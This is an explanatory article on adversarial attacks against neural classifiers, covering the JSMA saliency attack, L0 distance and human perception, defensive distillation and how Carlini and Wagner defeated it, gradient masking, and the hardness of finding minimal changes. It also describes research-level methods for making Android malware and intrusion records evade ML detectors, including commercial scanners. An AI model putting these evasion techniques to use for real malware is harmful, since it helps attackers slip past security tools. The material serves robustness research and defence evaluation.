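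| Images | Recognised as a digit | Read as the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | not given | 71% |

The first row comes from 74 participants and 222 images, and the other two from 184 participants and 1,707 images. The threshold of 14.29% is 112 pixels, the most the main experiment allowed. Below it, people misread about one image in ten, compared with one in twenty unaltered images. A small share of the attack's successes were therefore images whose original digit people could no longer read reliably.

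A third group of 203 people judged 5,355 images in which the attack had used steps of different sizes. (The three groups add up to more than 349, so some people must have taken part more than once.) When the attack changed pixels by at most 0.7, people read the digits about as well as the originals. With full steps of 1, their accuracy was about 90%. Smaller steps make the attack change more pixels, so images with a larger L0 distance could be easier to read.

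Papernot and colleagues also write that people cannot perceive the alterations. The study doesn't support this, because neither of its questions was about whether an image looked altered. Anyone can read a 3 with thirty white specks around it and still see the specks. Papernot and colleagues even remark that removed ink seemed harder to notice than added ink.

Other researchers have repeated the stronger reading. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites the experiment as evidence that the L0 distance approximates human visual perception well. It also converts the thresholds into pixel counts for CIFAR-10, although the participants judged only handwritten digits.

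### Where the count misleads

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured visibility directly. Participants strengthened alterations to photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat step by step until they could just see them. Each photograph was 299 × 299 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 255. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. The table gives the median results for four alterations to the cat photograph.

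| Alteration | Pixels changed | Colour values changed | Change per value when just noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered red values | 288 | 288 | 62 |
| Red values around the eyes | 288 | 288 | 37 |
| Rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels, all colours | 96 | 288 | 35 |
| Square of 101 × 101 pixels, all colours | 10,201 | 30,603 | 12 |

Each alteration in the table became visible at its own strength, so people weren't judging alterations by L0 distance. If they had been, visibility would have depended only on whether the number of changed values passed a threshold for that photograph, however strong or faint the changes were. The first two rows also rule out L2, L∞ and every related distance as models of perception. People noticed a change around the eyes sooner than a scattered one, but these distances depend only on how many values change and by how much.

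The number of changed pixels, or L0 distance, can be a poor guide to how visible a change is. Many participants never noticed a change to a single red value, even at 128 levels, the largest change tested. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a colour value by one level out of 255. This change is invisible, but its L0 distance can be as high as 89,401 pixels, the whole image. By contrast, a single white pixel is easy to spot on the small black background of an MNIST digit.

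Sen and colleagues tested people who had just seen the original photograph. An inspector who sees only the altered version might miss much stronger changes.

For colour images, the L0 distance also depends on whether it counts pixels or colour values. The first and third alterations in the table both change 288 colour values, but one changes 288 pixels and the other 96. Carlini and Wagner chose pixels because they see no point in a limit that lets an attacker change one colour of a pixel but not the others. They relax this rule when they compare their attack with others that count colour values separately.

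Whether a budget counts pixels or colour values affects what an attacker can change. An attacker with a budget of 10 pixels can change up to 30 colour values, all within those 10 pixels. An attacker with a budget of 30 colour values can make all the same changes, and can also spread them over 30 pixels. Robust accuracy against the best possible attack is therefore the same or lower under the second budget. A claim of robustness to "30 changes" means little if readers can't tell whether the changes are to pixels or colour values.

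Changing a few pixels can also change the correct label of an image. For example, a few extra pixels can close the top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that searches for changes to MNIST digits, small by L0 or L∞, that alter the correct label but not the network's answer. Forty people classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and they did not give some of the altered digits their original label. A network that still gives the original label for those digits is wrong, but anyone who assumes that small changes always preserve the label would count it as robust.

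### Adding features to Android apps

Counting changed features makes more sense when nobody has to look at the input. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted JSMA to networks that detect malicious Android apps. They used the DREBIN dataset, which has 123,453 harmless apps and 5,560 malicious ones. It describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests access to the camera or calls a particular system function. An average malicious app has only 62 of these features.

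One of the main weaknesses of the L0 distance is that it ignores how much each feature changes. This does not matter for binary features, because every changed feature changes by exactly 1. Changing k features therefore always gives an L2 distance of √k and an L∞ distance of 1.

To keep the altered apps working and similar to the originals, Grosse and colleagues let the attack add at most 20 features and remove none. The added features had to come from the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests, because adding a line there doesn't interfere with the code.

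At each step, the attack uses the derivative to estimate how much each missing feature would raise the probability of the "harmless" label, adds the best one and recalculates. Because it uses softmax probabilities, it doesn't need to search over pairs of features. But it can't take small steps, because adding a feature changes its value from 0 to 1, even when the derivative poorly predicts the effect of so large a change.

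Grosse and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers and measured the share of malware that each detected before the attack but missed afterwards. They summarise this share as 60% to 80%, leaving aside unusual cases, but it ranged from 35% to 84% across all the networks they list. The attack added between 10 and 18 features on average. Networks trained on more malware were generally harder to fool.

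Reducing the number of input features did not protect the network. When Grosse and colleagues trained networks only on manifest features, all of which the attacker could add, the attack's success rate reached 99% in the worst case.

*Android HIV* (2018) extended the attack beyond the manifest to the app's code. Its version of JSMA also inserts instructions that never run, which add features that the detector extracts from the code.

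### From feature vectors to working programs

An attack on a list of features produces only a modified list, and the attacker still has to create an input, such as a program, that matches it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, argue that this is often the hardest part. The step is trivial for images, because the features are the pixels, but there is generally no way to work backwards from features to a program.

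Suppose that the attack calls for a certain system function. The program then needs valid parameters for the call and perhaps some extra libraries, which add features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If z is the original program, T the attacker's edits and φ the function that extracts features, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where x is the original list of features, δ is the change that the attack asked for and η is the side effects. The attacker can't usually calculate η in advance, and it may push the detector's score in either direction.

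They also say that an attack on real objects has to specify which edits the attacker can make, which tests the edited object must still pass, whether it would look plausible to a human inspector, and which automatic clean-up steps it must survive. They then prove that a program can evade the detector only if some permitted change to its features would. They also prove that, if such a change exists, the attacker can evade the detector when they can produce every permitted combination of features exactly, with no side effects. Attackers can do this with images, but seldom with programs.

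The objection is weaker against Grosse and colleagues' attack than against attacks that modify code, because adding a line to a manifest is easy. Pierazzi and colleagues accept that the apps would keep working, but they object that a simple clean-up could undo the attack, for example by ignoring permissions that the app never uses. They also see little reason for a limit of 20 features, because an attacker has no reason to stop there if adding more doesn't break the app.

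One attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. It evaded Drebin, a detector that adds up the weights of an app's features. It also evaded Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features.

How much side effects matter in practice is less clear. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a refined set of Drebin features. But they can make a count of changed features badly wrong. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reran a repaired version of the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. On average, the attack changed 20.7 features against Drebin, where 5.0 were expected, and 26.6 against Sec-SVM, where 13.3 were expected. Within the apps themselves, it altered more than 900 components on average, so a small L0 distance between two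 feature lists can accompany a very large change to the program.

### Network traffic

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) built similar constraints into JSMA itself and attacked networks that detect intrusions in records of internet traffic. They chose the L0 distance because nobody looks at these records, which makes visual similarity irrelevant, and because an attacker may control only some of the features. For instance, an attacker has little control over a message's round-trip time.

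One dataset used by Sheatsley and colleagues, NSL-KDD, describes each connection by 41 features, which become 123 when each category gets its own input to the neural network. Many combinations are impossible, because some services run only over certain protocols. They learned the rules from the training data. The attack may combine a feature and a protocol if the two occur together there at least once. This allowed 112 features with TCP, but only 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP.

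One version of JSMA can raise or lower each feature and repairs the record after every change. If it switches a UDP connection to a service that needs TCP, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets to 0 every feature that TCP doesn't allow. These repairs count towards the L0 distance.

The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. In one run on NSL-KDD, it disguised almost every targeted record as harmless traffic by changing about four features on average. When Sheatsley and colleagues let the attacker control only five features, chosen at random, about half the attempts still succeeded.

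The networks were poor detectors to begin with, at about 77% accuracy. In the run just described, the network labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 attack records in the test data as harmless before anyone altered them. The near-perfect success rate applies only to the remaining 3,884.

The rules also ensure only that a record describes a possible connection, not that the intrusion still works. An intrusion that depends on UDP, for example, may fail over TCP. Sheatsley and colleagues ran further tests in which the attacker had to preserve the attack's behaviour, and report that many adversarial examples were still possible. However, they altered records of traffic rather than the traffic itself.

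### Malware evasion in 2026

Scano and colleagues tested whether apps altered by attacks still worked as intended. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes and compared the system functions each version called. Most earlier studies had checked only that an app could be installed and opened. Scano and colleagues tested the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, two other published attacks (ADE and AdvDroidZero) and their own attack, DroidBreaker, which makes much smaller edits.

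| Attack | Altered apps that ran without crashing | Altered apps that behaved as before |
|---|---|---|
| Code copying, as released | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Code copying, after two repairs | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
| ADE | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Scano and colleagues report both 32 and 38 for the repaired attack. The unrepaired release built only 4 of the 100 apps they tried against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM.

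Counting broken apps inflates an attack's success rate. On one dataset, AdvDroidZero got 84% of apps past Drebin, but Scano and colleagues estimate that only 48% both evaded it and still worked. For DroidBreaker, the figures were 94% and 86%. The comparison comes from DroidBreaker's own developers, and a missing function call in a four-minute run doesn't prove that an app's malicious part has failed. Still, the earlier attacks produced many apps that crash, which are useless to an attacker.

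DroidBreaker also worked against commercial products. Scano and colleagues uploaded apps to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through about 70 virus scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the altered ones. Signing the original apps with a new certificate, without changing the code, lowered the figure to 22%, so about a third of the drop required no adversarial changes.

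*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker less information. The attacker sees only whether the detector labels an app malicious or harmless, and first practises on a different detector to learn which edits tend to work. Against seven Android detectors, it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. Its edits copy code from harmless apps, which McFadden and colleagues assume preserves an app's behaviour because it only adds code. The repaired code-copying attack in the table also only added code, but at least 12 of its 50 apps behaved differently afterwards, so *REPLICANT*'s success rate with working malware may be lower.

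McFadden and colleagues then used their attack for adversarial training, which cut the success rate of two attacks with full access to the detector to below 17%. But the protection weakened as the attacker became able to make more edits that the defender had not used in training. A budget of k changed features would not reveal this weakness, because it limits how many changes the attacker can make but not which ones.

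## Why defensive distillation stopped the attack but gave little protection

Defensive distillation, a method of training neural networks, almost completely stopped JSMA. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Four of the five researchers had also worked on JSMA. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner showed that distilled networks were nearly as easy to fool as ordinary ones. Distillation had disrupted JSMA's calculations without removing the adversarial examples.

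### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress networks, in which a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one produces. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, and adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

Fⱼ = exp(Zⱼ/T) / (exp(Z₁/T) + exp(Z₂/T) + … + exp(Zₙ/T))

From here on, T stands for the temperature, not the target derivative in a saliency map. The ordinary softmax has T = 1. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together without changing their order. For example, logits of 2.9 and 2.1 give probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 1, but 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 20.

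The defender follows four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities, which are called soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

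A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, it might give the digit 7 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 1 a probability of 0.4. Papernot and colleagues expected the extra information to keep the second network from fitting individual training images too closely, so that its outputs would change more gradually around each image.

They also made a mathematical argument based on the derivatives of the softmax probabilities, whose formula gains a factor of 1/T at temperature T. They reasoned that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature gives smaller derivatives, which are harder for an attack like JSMA to exploit. The temperature returns to 1 in the last step, but they expected the network's weights to preserve the lower sensitivity. They called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

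### The reported protection

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They ran JSMA on 100 test images from each dataset, once for each of the nine wrong classes, and let it change at most 112 features per attempt.

| Training temperature | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
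| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, the attack on MNIST succeeded in only about 4 of 900 attempts. Distillation never lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 1.37 percentage points on either dataset.

The derivatives also shrank. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 of them with distillation at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues concluded that distillation had made the network smoother, and reported reductions by factors of more than 10³⁰. But the factor 1/T in their formula accounts for only a hundredfold reduction at T = 100. They also ran the experiments in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds the smallest numbers to 0.

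"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" measured robustness as the smallest number of features that JSMA changed for each image, averaged over the test set. On MNIST, distillation raised this average from 1.55% of the features to 14.08%. The attack stopped after changing 14.29% of the features, so the higher figure probably reflects mostly failed attempts rather than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

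The defence also seemed to work against other attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation at T = 100 cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

### Why both versions of JSMA stalled

The mathematical argument for distillation assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. At T = 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network can produce confident probabilities only by making its logits about 100 times larger. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST, where the L1 norm of an image's ten logits (the sum of their absolute values) averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

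Large logits stop JSMA-F, the version of the attack that uses probabilities. The first network in the table is a hypothetical one with two classes, whose logit for the current label is 5 higher than its logit for the target. Raising one pixel closes this gap at a steady rate of 8 per unit. The second network is the same, except that all its logits are 100 times larger.

| | Original network | Logits multiplied by 100 |
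|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits | 5 | 500 |
| Rate at which the pixel closes the gap | 8 | 800 |
| Derivative of the target's probability | 0.053 | 6 × 10⁻²¹⁵ |
| Same derivative in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.053 | 0 |
| Rise in the pixel that closes the gap | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Both networks give every image the same label, and the same change to the pixel makes both misclassify the image. But JSMA-F computes a derivative of 0 in the second network, so it cannot use the derivative to choose this pixel over any other. A logit gap of a little over 100 is enough for 32-bit arithmetic to round the target's probability to 0.

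Papernot and colleagues used JSMA-Z in the original experiments. They used JSMA-F against the distilled networks, as they told Carlini and Wagner privately.

JSMA-Z uses logits, so this rounding does not affect it. Carlini and Wagner still found that the attack failed on distilled networks, and they blamed the equal weight it gives every non-target class. A made-up example with three classes shows the problem.

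| Class | Logit before | Effect of raising one pixel | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current label | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Target | 5 | +10 | 15 |
| Unlikely class | −100 | +15 | −85 |

Raising the pixel would change the label to the target. But JSMA-Z requires the combined logits of the other classes to fall, and here they rise by 15, so it rejects the pixel. The whole rise comes from a class whose probability is practically 0 before and after the change.

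Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits larger. Larger logits alone can't magnify it, because multiplying all the logits by 100 also multiplies all their derivatives by 100, so the same pairs of pixels qualify and rank in the same order. If JSMA-Z works on the ordinary network and fails on the distilled one, distillation must also have changed how the unlikely classes respond to pixels relative to the leading ones.

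Large logits may also explain why distillation stopped JSMA when training on fixed soft labels did not. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on labels that gave 0.9 to the correct class and a small value to each of the others, instead of the teacher's probabilities. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, and they concluded that the teacher's probabilities contained useful information about how the classes were related. But at an ordinary temperature, a network can match a label of 0.9 with small logits, so JSMA-F would still have had usable derivatives.

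### Breaking the defence

A few changes to JSMA were enough to defeat distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by 100 before applying the softmax, which made the derivatives usable again. They also replaced the product in the saliency map with a difference. When applied to probabilities, this rule picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

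The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

They then developed new attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. These attacks look for a small change that also minimises

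f = max(largest non-target logit − target logit, −κ)

where κ (kappa) sets how far the target must lead. With κ = 0, the attack only needs the target to catch up with its strongest rival. This formula avoids both of JSMA's problems, because it doesn't use the softmax and ignores every class except the target and its strongest rival. In the three-class example, f falls from 5 to 0 as the pixel rises, whatever happens to the unlikely class.

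All three attacks succeeded on every image against networks distilled at T = 100. On MNIST, the L0 attack had to change only about three more pixels than against an undefended network. The next table shows the average size of the changes for randomly chosen targets under the other two distances.

| Distance and dataset | Undefended network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
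| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation made some attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, the change needed to fool the network nearly doubled, but only to an L∞ distance of 0.023, or about 6 levels on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. But the average L2 distance between the inputs and the adversarial examples that their own attack found had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often without moving the adversarial examples any further from the inputs.

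Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. Raising the attack parameter κ produced examples that the ordinary network misclassified more confidently, and these transferred more often. Between two ordinary networks, nearly all the examples transferred at κ = 20, but reaching 100% on the distilled network required κ = 40.

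Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that TGSM, a much simpler attack than Carlini and Wagner's, also gets past distillation.

### The mistaken inference

Papernot and colleagues had shown that one version of JSMA rarely reached its target within 112 changes against a distilled network. They assumed an attacker with access to the trained network and concluded that distillation made networks resilient to adversarial examples. In effect, they took the failure of one attack to mean that any attacker with that access would fail.

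The attack's failure shows that a network is robust only if the attack finds an adversarial example whenever the budget allows one. Papernot and colleagues came close to claiming this when they described existing attacks as "designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". They added that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about distillation could adapt to it. But JSMA is a greedy search that can miss adversarial examples even on ordinary networks, and an attacker who can see the logits can adapt by dividing them by 100.

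Papernot et al. acknowledged that distillation might be vulnerable to other attacks and called for more tests. But testing more attacks would not have been enough if large logits disabled them in the same way. Carlini and Wagner recommend finding out why an attack fails before treating its failure as evidence of robustness.

### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking when it makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. A robust network has no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, so every attack within that budget fails, whether or not it uses gradients.

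Small derivatives are therefore weak evidence of robustness. In the two-class example, multiplying the logits by 100 reduced the derivative of the target's probability to almost 0, but the pixel still had to rise by only 0.625 to reach the decision boundary. A defence would make that network more robust to changes in the pixel only if it widened the gap between the logits relative to the rate at which the pixel closes it. Distillation could increase both the gap and the rate while leaving their ratio almost unchanged.

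Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list four signs of gradient masking:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.

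All four are signs that the gradient-based attack is missing adversarial examples. For instance, a well-designed attack should always succeed when there is no limit on the change. Distillation showed the second sign when examples made for an ordinary network fooled a distilled network that had resisted JSMA. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. The table shows three of the defeated defences, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

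| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in sudden jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real encoding, but calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of it. To defeat random resizing and padding, they averaged the gradient over many random sizes and paddings.

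PixelDefend uses a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic images) to clean up each image before classification. This takes so many steps that the gradient can vanish. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the cleaning had changed nothing.

The other two defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness reported for either. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks within the same budget. Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding seemed to raise robust accuracy to 80%, but the new attack cut it to 30%. The combination was less robust than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

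### Later cases

Researchers continued to overestimate the robustness of new defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had, often by more than 10 percentage points. Causes of the overestimates included gradient masking and poorly tuned attacks.

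Even AutoAttack can miss gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a network that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but 10.9% under attacks designed for this defence.

The first version of their report overstated the attack's success because a bug allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. One of the defence's developers found the error. To prevent such mistakes, Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

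*Keep It Real* (2025) provides a clear case of gradient masking. It examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, to try to remove adversarial changes. With one compression model, Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under a white-box attack, so the attack had no effect. A black-box attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 48.76%, and this difference is the second warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. An adaptive attack that approximated the compression step with another network reduced accuracy to 0.98%. Models that reconstructed more realistic images lost little accuracy under the same kind of adaptive attack, so gradient masking does not explain all the measured robustness.

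Gradients can also vanish in networks that nobody has tried to defend. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to recognise whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on three of the networks because the computer rounded the gradients to 0, as it had with distillation. Some attacks failed even with no limit on the size of the change to the image. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by using differences between logits instead of the usual loss.

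Language models can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can break published defences. On two defences from Athalye and colleagues' study, agents reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 0% and from 79.1% to 4.7%.

The same mistake has appeared in research on model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a network's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had tested defences that alter gradients using fixed attacks that depend on those gradients. With simple changes, the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

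## How close saliency attacks come to the smallest possible change

At each step, JSMA changes the pixels with the highest saliency scores, and it never undoes a change. How close it gets to the smallest possible L0 distance depends on how the effects of different pixels combine. In a linear model with two classes, the effects add up, so a greedy attack can find the minimum. In a neural network, one pixel's effect can depend on which others have changed, and no known efficient method always finds the minimum.

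### When greedy choice is exact

Suppose that a linear model gives its current label a lead over the only other class of

G = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and that the label changes when G falls below 0. Each feature must stay between 0 and 1. The gain of a feature is the most that changing it can lower G. If wᵢ is positive, the attacker lowers the feature to 0 and gains wᵢxᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, the attacker raises it to 1 and gains |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ).

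An attacker who changes features in order of gain, largest first, and stops when the label changes has changed as few features as possible. The proof takes two lines:

1. The effects add up, so changing any k features lowers G by at most the sum of the k largest gains.
2. If changing the k features with the largest gains does not change the label, no other k features will.

JSMA doesn't follow this rule, even on a linear model. It ranks pixels by their derivatives and ignores how much each pixel's value can still change. It also changes pixels two at a time, all in the same direction.

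With more than two classes, an untargeted attacker can repeat the calculation for each wrong class and keep the smallest result. A targeted attacker has to raise the target class above all the others at once, and choosing features greedily can then miss the smallest change even though the model is linear. Suppose classes A and B both lead the target by 0.9, and three features reduce their leads as follows.

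| Feature | Reduces A's lead by | Reduces B's lead by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Changing features 1 and 2 is enough. A greedy attacker who adds up each feature's effects changes feature 3 first. That leaves both classes ahead by 0.2, so the attacker has to change the other two features as well.

### When features interact

Neural networks add a second difficulty. Most of them use units that output max(0, z), known as ReLU units, which do nothing until their input passes a threshold. Take a network with two classes in which the current label leads by

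G = 2.5 − 3 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − x₃ − x₄ − x₅

and start with all five features at 0.

| Features raised to 1 | Lead G | Label changes |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.5 | no |
| x₁ and x₂ | −0.5 | yes |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.5 | no |
| x₃, x₄ and x₅ | −0.5 | yes |

The smallest successful change alters only two features, x₁ and x₂. At the starting point, the derivatives of G with respect to both are 0, while x₃, x₄ and x₅ each lower G at a rate of 1, so a greedy attacker changes those three. Estimating each feature's individual effect more accurately would not help, because raising x₁ alone does not lower G.

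JSMA's search over pairs would not find the smallest change either. It scores a pair by adding the two features' separate derivatives, which gives 0 for x₁ and x₂. JSMA would raise x₃ and x₄, then x₅ together with x₁ or x₂, changing four features in total.

The error can be very large, limited only by the number of features. If 100 features worth 0.03 each replace x₃, x₄ and x₅, a greedy attacker changes 84 features when changing two would be enough.

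### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* as a question about explanations, such as the smallest change that would get a rejected paper accepted. Their "minimum change required" problem is to decide whether flipping at most k features of an input can change the label a model gives it, where each feature is yes-or-no and there are two labels.

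They proved that this problem can be solved efficiently for linear models but is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons (a type of feedforward network) with ReLU units. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed set of k features. But an efficient method that worked for every network would also solve a huge range of other problems for which no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

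The proof encodes vertex cover, a known hard problem, as a neural network. In vertex cover, the task is to choose k points in a diagram so that every line has at least one chosen end. The network has one input per point and outputs 1 only if every line has an end whose input is 1. When all the inputs are 0, the output is 0, and flipping k inputs changes it exactly when those k points cover all the lines. ReLU units can express this condition because max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND for yes-or-no inputs and max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT. Greedy choice fails in the five-feature example because of the same AND unit.

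This result concerns the worst case. The networks in the proof encode difficult diagrams, and a network trained on photographs might be much easier to analyse. The proof also uses yes-or-no features, like those of the Android malware detectors, rather than pixel intensities. Still, the result makes it very unlikely that any efficient attack can be guaranteed to find the smallest change on every network. Researchers therefore mostly judge attacks by comparing them with other attacks.

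### Removing pixels instead of adding them

The L0 attack that Carlini and Wagner used against distillation works in the opposite direction to JSMA. It begins with a change to the whole image and removes pixels from it:

1. Let every pixel change, and run the L2 attack to find an adversarial example.
2. For each pixel, multiply the size of its change by the derivative of the attack's objective at the altered image. The product estimates how much that pixel contributes.
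3. Restore the pixel that contributes least and forbid any further change to it.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution. Repeat until it fails, and keep the last success.

When Carlini and Wagner ignored the derivative in the second step and restored the pixel with the smallest change, the final L0 distance was 1.5 times as high.

This attack calculates derivatives at an image that is already adversarial, so the derivatives can reflect interactions between features that are absent at the original image. In the five-feature example, suppose all the features start at 1. The ReLU unit is now active, so x₁ and x₂ each have a derivative of −3 and the others have −1. Removing the features with the weakest derivatives first leaves x₁ and x₂, which is the true minimum. But the actual attack starts from a small L2 change and might never activate that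 unit.

Carlini and Wagner describe the result as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". A set is minimal if the attacker cannot drop any pixel from it and still succeed, and minimum if no smaller set works. In the example, x₃, x₄ and x₅ form a minimal set of three, but the minimum is two.

Each attack ran on 1,000 test images from each dataset and could change as many pixels as it needed. The table gives the average L0 distance for each attack with the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest.

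| Attack | MNIST: easiest | MNIST: random | MNIST: hardest | CIFAR-10: easiest | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every attack reached its target in all cases, except that JSMA-Z failed on 2% of the hardest MNIST cases. For random targets, JSMA changed about three to eight times as many pixels as the new attack. The new attack may not find the minimum, so JSMA changed on average at least that many times the minimum number of pixels. JSMA was two to ten times faster than the new attack.

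JSMA changed fewer pixels on average in the 2015 MNIST experiments, about 32. Those experiments used a different network and counted only attempts that succeeded within 112 changes.

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 48 pixels when any wrong label was acceptable and 410 for a random target, both under half a per cent of the image. They recorded JSMA as always failing because its search over pixel pairs would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations at every step. That result reflects a limit on computation and doesn't show how many pixels JSMA would need to change. The limit also applies only to JSMA-Z, since JSMA-F does not need the pair search.

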